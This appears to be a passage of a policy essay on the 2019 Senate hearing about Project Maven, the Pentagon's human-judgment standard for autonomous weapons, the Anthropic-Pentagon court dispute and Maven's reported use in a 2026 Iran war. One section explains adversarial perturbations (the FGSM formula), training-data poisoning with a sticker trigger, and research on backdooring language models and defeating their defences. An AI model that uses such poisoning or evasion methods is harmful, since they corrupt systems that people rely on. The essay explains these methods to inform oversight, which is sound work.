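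The federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defence work.

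Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, had also worried that AI models were unpredictable. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" when the court heard the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability may be a good reason for the Pentagon to distrust a supplier, but it is at least as good a reason to keep the model out of weapons that fire without a human decision, which was one of Anthropic's two conditions.

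On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argued in its petition that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thought a rehearing likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

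### Shanahan's comparison with 2018

General Shanahan, who had retired by then, commented on social media the day before Hegseth's deadline. He knew people would expect him to support the Pentagon because he had been "square in the middle of Project Maven & Google". "Yet I'm sympathetic to Anthropic's position," he wrote. "More so than I was to Google's in 2018."

Shanahan considered both of Anthropic's limits reasonable and thought that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", particularly in fully autonomous weapons. In a comment that the AI researcher Gary Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he called it "ludicrous even to suggest" putting any current language model in such a weapon.

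The comparison shows an opinion that Shanahan had kept out of his written answer to Peters. He knew enough about Google's position to judge it, and he found it less persuasive than he later found Anthropic's. The two cases differ in ways that would matter to someone who had run Maven. Google's employees wanted their company to stay out of war altogether, and Maven lost a supplier when Google left. Anthropic was already supplying the military and objected to two uses, one of which Shanahan also thought was beyond what the technology could do safely.

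His sympathy for Anthropic also fit what he had told Peters in 2019, that companies could decide whether and how to work with the Pentagon. He had also told Peters that the Pentagon's suppliers should support the full range of its missions, and by 2026 the Pentagon was insisting on this.

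## What did the hearing settle about human judgment over the use of force?

The hearing settled very little. General Shanahan told the senators that existing policy, testing and the law of war would constrain military AI, but nobody asked him how much human judgment a strike required or who had to exercise it. The Pentagon already had a written standard in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Shanahan referred to a "DOD directive" without naming it, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's printed record contains neither the directive's number nor its key phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

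### What Shanahan told Peters

Peters said many people feared that AI would "cross some ethical lines", particularly in military operations. In his spoken answer, Shanahan said that every new technology, including AI, raises questions of lawful, safe and ethical use. He then called Maven's algorithms "light years away" from fully autonomous weapons and from Skynet, the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

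The comparison made autonomous weapons sound more futuristic than they were. Under Pentagon policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Phalanx guns on Navy ships had been able to detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves since the 1980s. Shanahan told Peters that people seemed to see autonomous weapons with general intelligence as the worst case, whereas he thought in terms of narrow AI. A narrow system does one kind of task, but it can still choose a target and fire.

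The Pentagon's interest also went well beyond sorting video. Highnam's prepared statement lists automatic target recognition and "dynamic kill-chains" among DARPA's uses of AI. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. No senator asked about either use.

Shanahan next pointed out that Pentagon policy already governed autonomy in weapons. He said the directive had several sections on what the department must do before testing and fielding such technology, but he did not describe them.

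He added that Maven had never fielded an algorithm without rigorous testing, and that fully autonomous systems would face even more. He gave no error rates and did not explain what an algorithm had to do to pass. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Heinrich that operators were supposed to try the first version of an algorithm and report that it was "not good enough". This is a reasonable way to improve software while analysts check its output, but it means an algorithm could pass Maven's tests and still be unreliable.

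Shanahan also promised that anything the Pentagon fielded would comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and "commanders' judgment". This was the closest anyone came to the directive's standard, but it left open whether a commander had to judge each target or could approve an operation and let software find the targets within it.

### What the senators left open

Peters worried that adversaries might not follow the same rules, so that American troops could face autonomous systems built with fewer constraints. None of the witnesses addressed this concern, because he went straight on to ask about philosophers and ethicists. Highnam replied that DARPA had held a conference for about 700 people the week before, with an ethics panel led by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary. Highnam then turned to technical problems, such as the bias engineers can introduce when choosing training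 data.

Peters's worry could justify both seeking international rules and loosening American ones to keep up. Shanahan leaned toward both policies in his written answer to Hirono. He wanted the JAIC to work with allies on international norms "while precluding unnecessary restrictions" on what the United States could develop and field.

Hirono had asked who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. Shanahan wrote that responsibility would be "widely shared" among developers, trainers, leaders, users and others, and he gave Heinrich almost the same answer. It is sensible for everyone who builds or uses a system to take responsibility for it, but Shanahan named no official, so Hirono still did not know who would answer for a mistake. He could have been more specific about weapons, because the directive assigns duties to particular officials.

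The senators did not ask how long a person should spend checking a target that software had proposed, what evidence that person should see, or whether one approval could cover many targets. These questions mattered for Maven even if it never became an autonomous weapon.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The policy in force at the time of the hearing was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), with administrative changes made in 2017. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate".

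The rule cannot mean that a person must approve every strike, because the directive allows autonomous weapons, which by definition can attack without further human input. Human judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides where to use the weapon, against what and for how long. The directive also requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions from an operator.

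How closely officials must examine a weapon depends on what it does:

| Type of weapon | Approval under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets that a person has selected, though software may find and rank them | Ordinary procedures |
| Human-supervised: defends a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, without selecting people as targets | Ordinary procedures |
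| Autonomous, but using only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming | Ordinary procedures |
| Other autonomous weapons | Senior review, twice |

The senior review required the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence to approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, they checked the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they needed a completed legal review and evidence that the weapon worked under realistic conditions and that its operators could understand and deactivate it. If the military need was urgent, the deputy defence secretary could waive everything except the legal review.

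The directive therefore sets out a process for approving autonomous weapons and does not ban them. In principle, the three officials could approve one that selects people as targets. The directive also applies only to the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### The panda and the stop sign

Highnam gave the most concrete evidence about the limits of AI when he showed the senators two examples in his opening testimony. In the first, an image classifier recognised a panda. After someone added a faint pattern to the picture, the classifier identified the animal as a gibbon "with high certainty", although the two pictures looked the same to a person.

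The example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They calculated the altered picture, x′, from the original picture, x, as follows:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the model's internal settings, and J measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, shifting every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the error.

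For the panda image, ε was 0.007, about one step on the 256-step brightness scale of an ordinary image file. The model classified the original image as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence and the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

Such small changes matter because they add up. In a simple linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε lets the attack shift the output by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight were 0.01, changing each number by just 0.007 would move the output by about 10.5. Highnam called the added pattern "noise", but it was not random, because the researchers had calculated it to push the model towards a mistake.

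His second example was a stop sign with a small sticker on it, which a "highly trained system" classified as a speed limit sign. The printed record does not reproduce his slide, but he called the sticker yellow after first calling it white. His description of a yellow sticker matches a photograph in *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who put a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office.

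If that was his source, the weakness was different from the one in the panda example. Gu and his colleagues poisoned the training data with pictures of stop signs that had stickers on them and were labelled as speed limit signs. The trained model misread more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker but still did well on ordinary pictures. Highnam presented the example as a new form of camouflage and did not mention the poisoning, though his prepared statement warns that an enemy could corrupt training data.

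This matters for Shanahan's assurance about testing because a poisoned model can pass if the tester does not know to include the sticker. Ordinary photographs also will not reveal the model's weakness in the panda example, so a tester has to attack the model deliberately to find it.

Both kinds of weakness persisted in newer systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more data. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models and defeated most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

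These tests did not involve military systems, whose training data may be harder for outsiders to reach. But the Pentagon may become less able to look for such weaknesses itself. Its 2026 budget request proposed cutting funding by two-thirds for the office that oversees realistic weapons testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

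### New principles, same standard

Shanahan had told Peters that the Defense Innovation Board was spending a year on AI principles for defence, with hearings open to anyone concerned. The board published its proposals on schedule in October 2019. On 21 February 2020, the defence secretary adopted five principles requiring the Pentagon's use of AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

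In *AI Principles* (2019), the board recommended that people remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The version the Pentagon adopted omits "outcomes". Pentagon staff may still be legally responsible for what happens, but the board's wording would have been a clearer answer to Hirono.

The Department of Defense added the principles to the directive in its reissued version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new version provides for a working group to advise on reviews and includes a flowchart showing which weapons need one. It also requires attacks to stay within the geographic area, as well as the time, that commanders intend, and calls for a new review if an approved weapon changes substantially.

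Other rules became looser. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles no longer need senior review if they target only equipment. The 2012 text barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets if they lost contact with their operators, but the 2023 text omits this rule. The 2023 text also no longer excludes the legal part of the review from what the deputy secretary can waive, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

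The 2023 revision of the directive kept the same standard of human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity in the 2012 version. Breaking Defense quoted a description of the revision as "not a major policy change", and advocates and experts told the outlet that the flowchart and working group would help officials navigate the process. The 2023 directive was still the policy in July 2026, when the Arms Control Association said the standard lacked a clear definition. That month, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

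### Maven in the Iran war

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested Shanahan's assurances. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's version of Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. That average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because many people can work at once and planners may have chosen some targets well in advance. But the pace makes it hard to avoid asking how much checking is enough, which the senators never did.

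One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven was reportedly running Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

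The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, what information the people who approved the strike saw, or why the warnings had no effect. Palantir's denial and the officials' account could both be correct, because software given old information about a building might have worked as designed and still led people to the wrong target. Highnam had told the senators that missing data and uncertainty about where data came from were problems for machine learning, but testing an algorithm would not necessarily show that a particular record was out of date.

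Directive 3000.09 probably offered little protection in Maven's case. Maven helps people find and choose targets but does not fire anything, and the 2023 version of the directive excludes systems that are not weapons. Even if the Pentagon considered Maven part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the system would not need senior review as long as a person selected the targets. The 2020 principles are more relevant because they require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in the use of AI generally, but they do not specify what a person must check before approving a target.

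Shanahan was right that Maven was not a fully autonomous weapon, and if Amodei's account is correct, people were still making the final decisions seven years later. The reports about Minab suggest this was not enough. A person who approves a target without the time or information to question it meets the requirement for a human decision but adds little judgment.

### Congress tries to define the standard

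On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee, whose subcommittee had held the 2019 hearing, finished a draft of the 2027 defence authorization act that would put the standard into law. It would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association reports that it also sets out what systems would need in practice:

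- supervision by human operators, who receive adequate monitoring data
- a way to intervene or stop the system, and fail-safes that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

The draft would write the directive's review process into law and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not using it to choose nuclear targets. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

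Records of how a system selected its targets would help investigators see what the software had proposed, and why, after a strike like the one in Minab. The other requirements would do more for autonomous weapons than for software like Maven. An operator can supervise a system and have the power to stop it, yet still approve a bad target because the information is wrong. None of the requirements sets a minimum amount of checking for each target.

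On 3 December, Congress was still working on the defence bill and considering whether to add stricter controls on chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The committee's definition was therefore not yet law.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to use many more autonomous systems. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in a speech at Quantico, Virginia (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Owen West took leave as director of the DIU, Brown's old job, to lead the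 preparations.

A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander of the Autonomous Warfare Command and aimed for initial operations to begin by 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command's mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. Many of these may be remotely piloted drones, which are not autonomous weapons if a person selects their targets. The command needs authorization from Congress, and the Senate committee's draft already proposed a similar one. But according to the memo, Hegseth could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not pass legislation.
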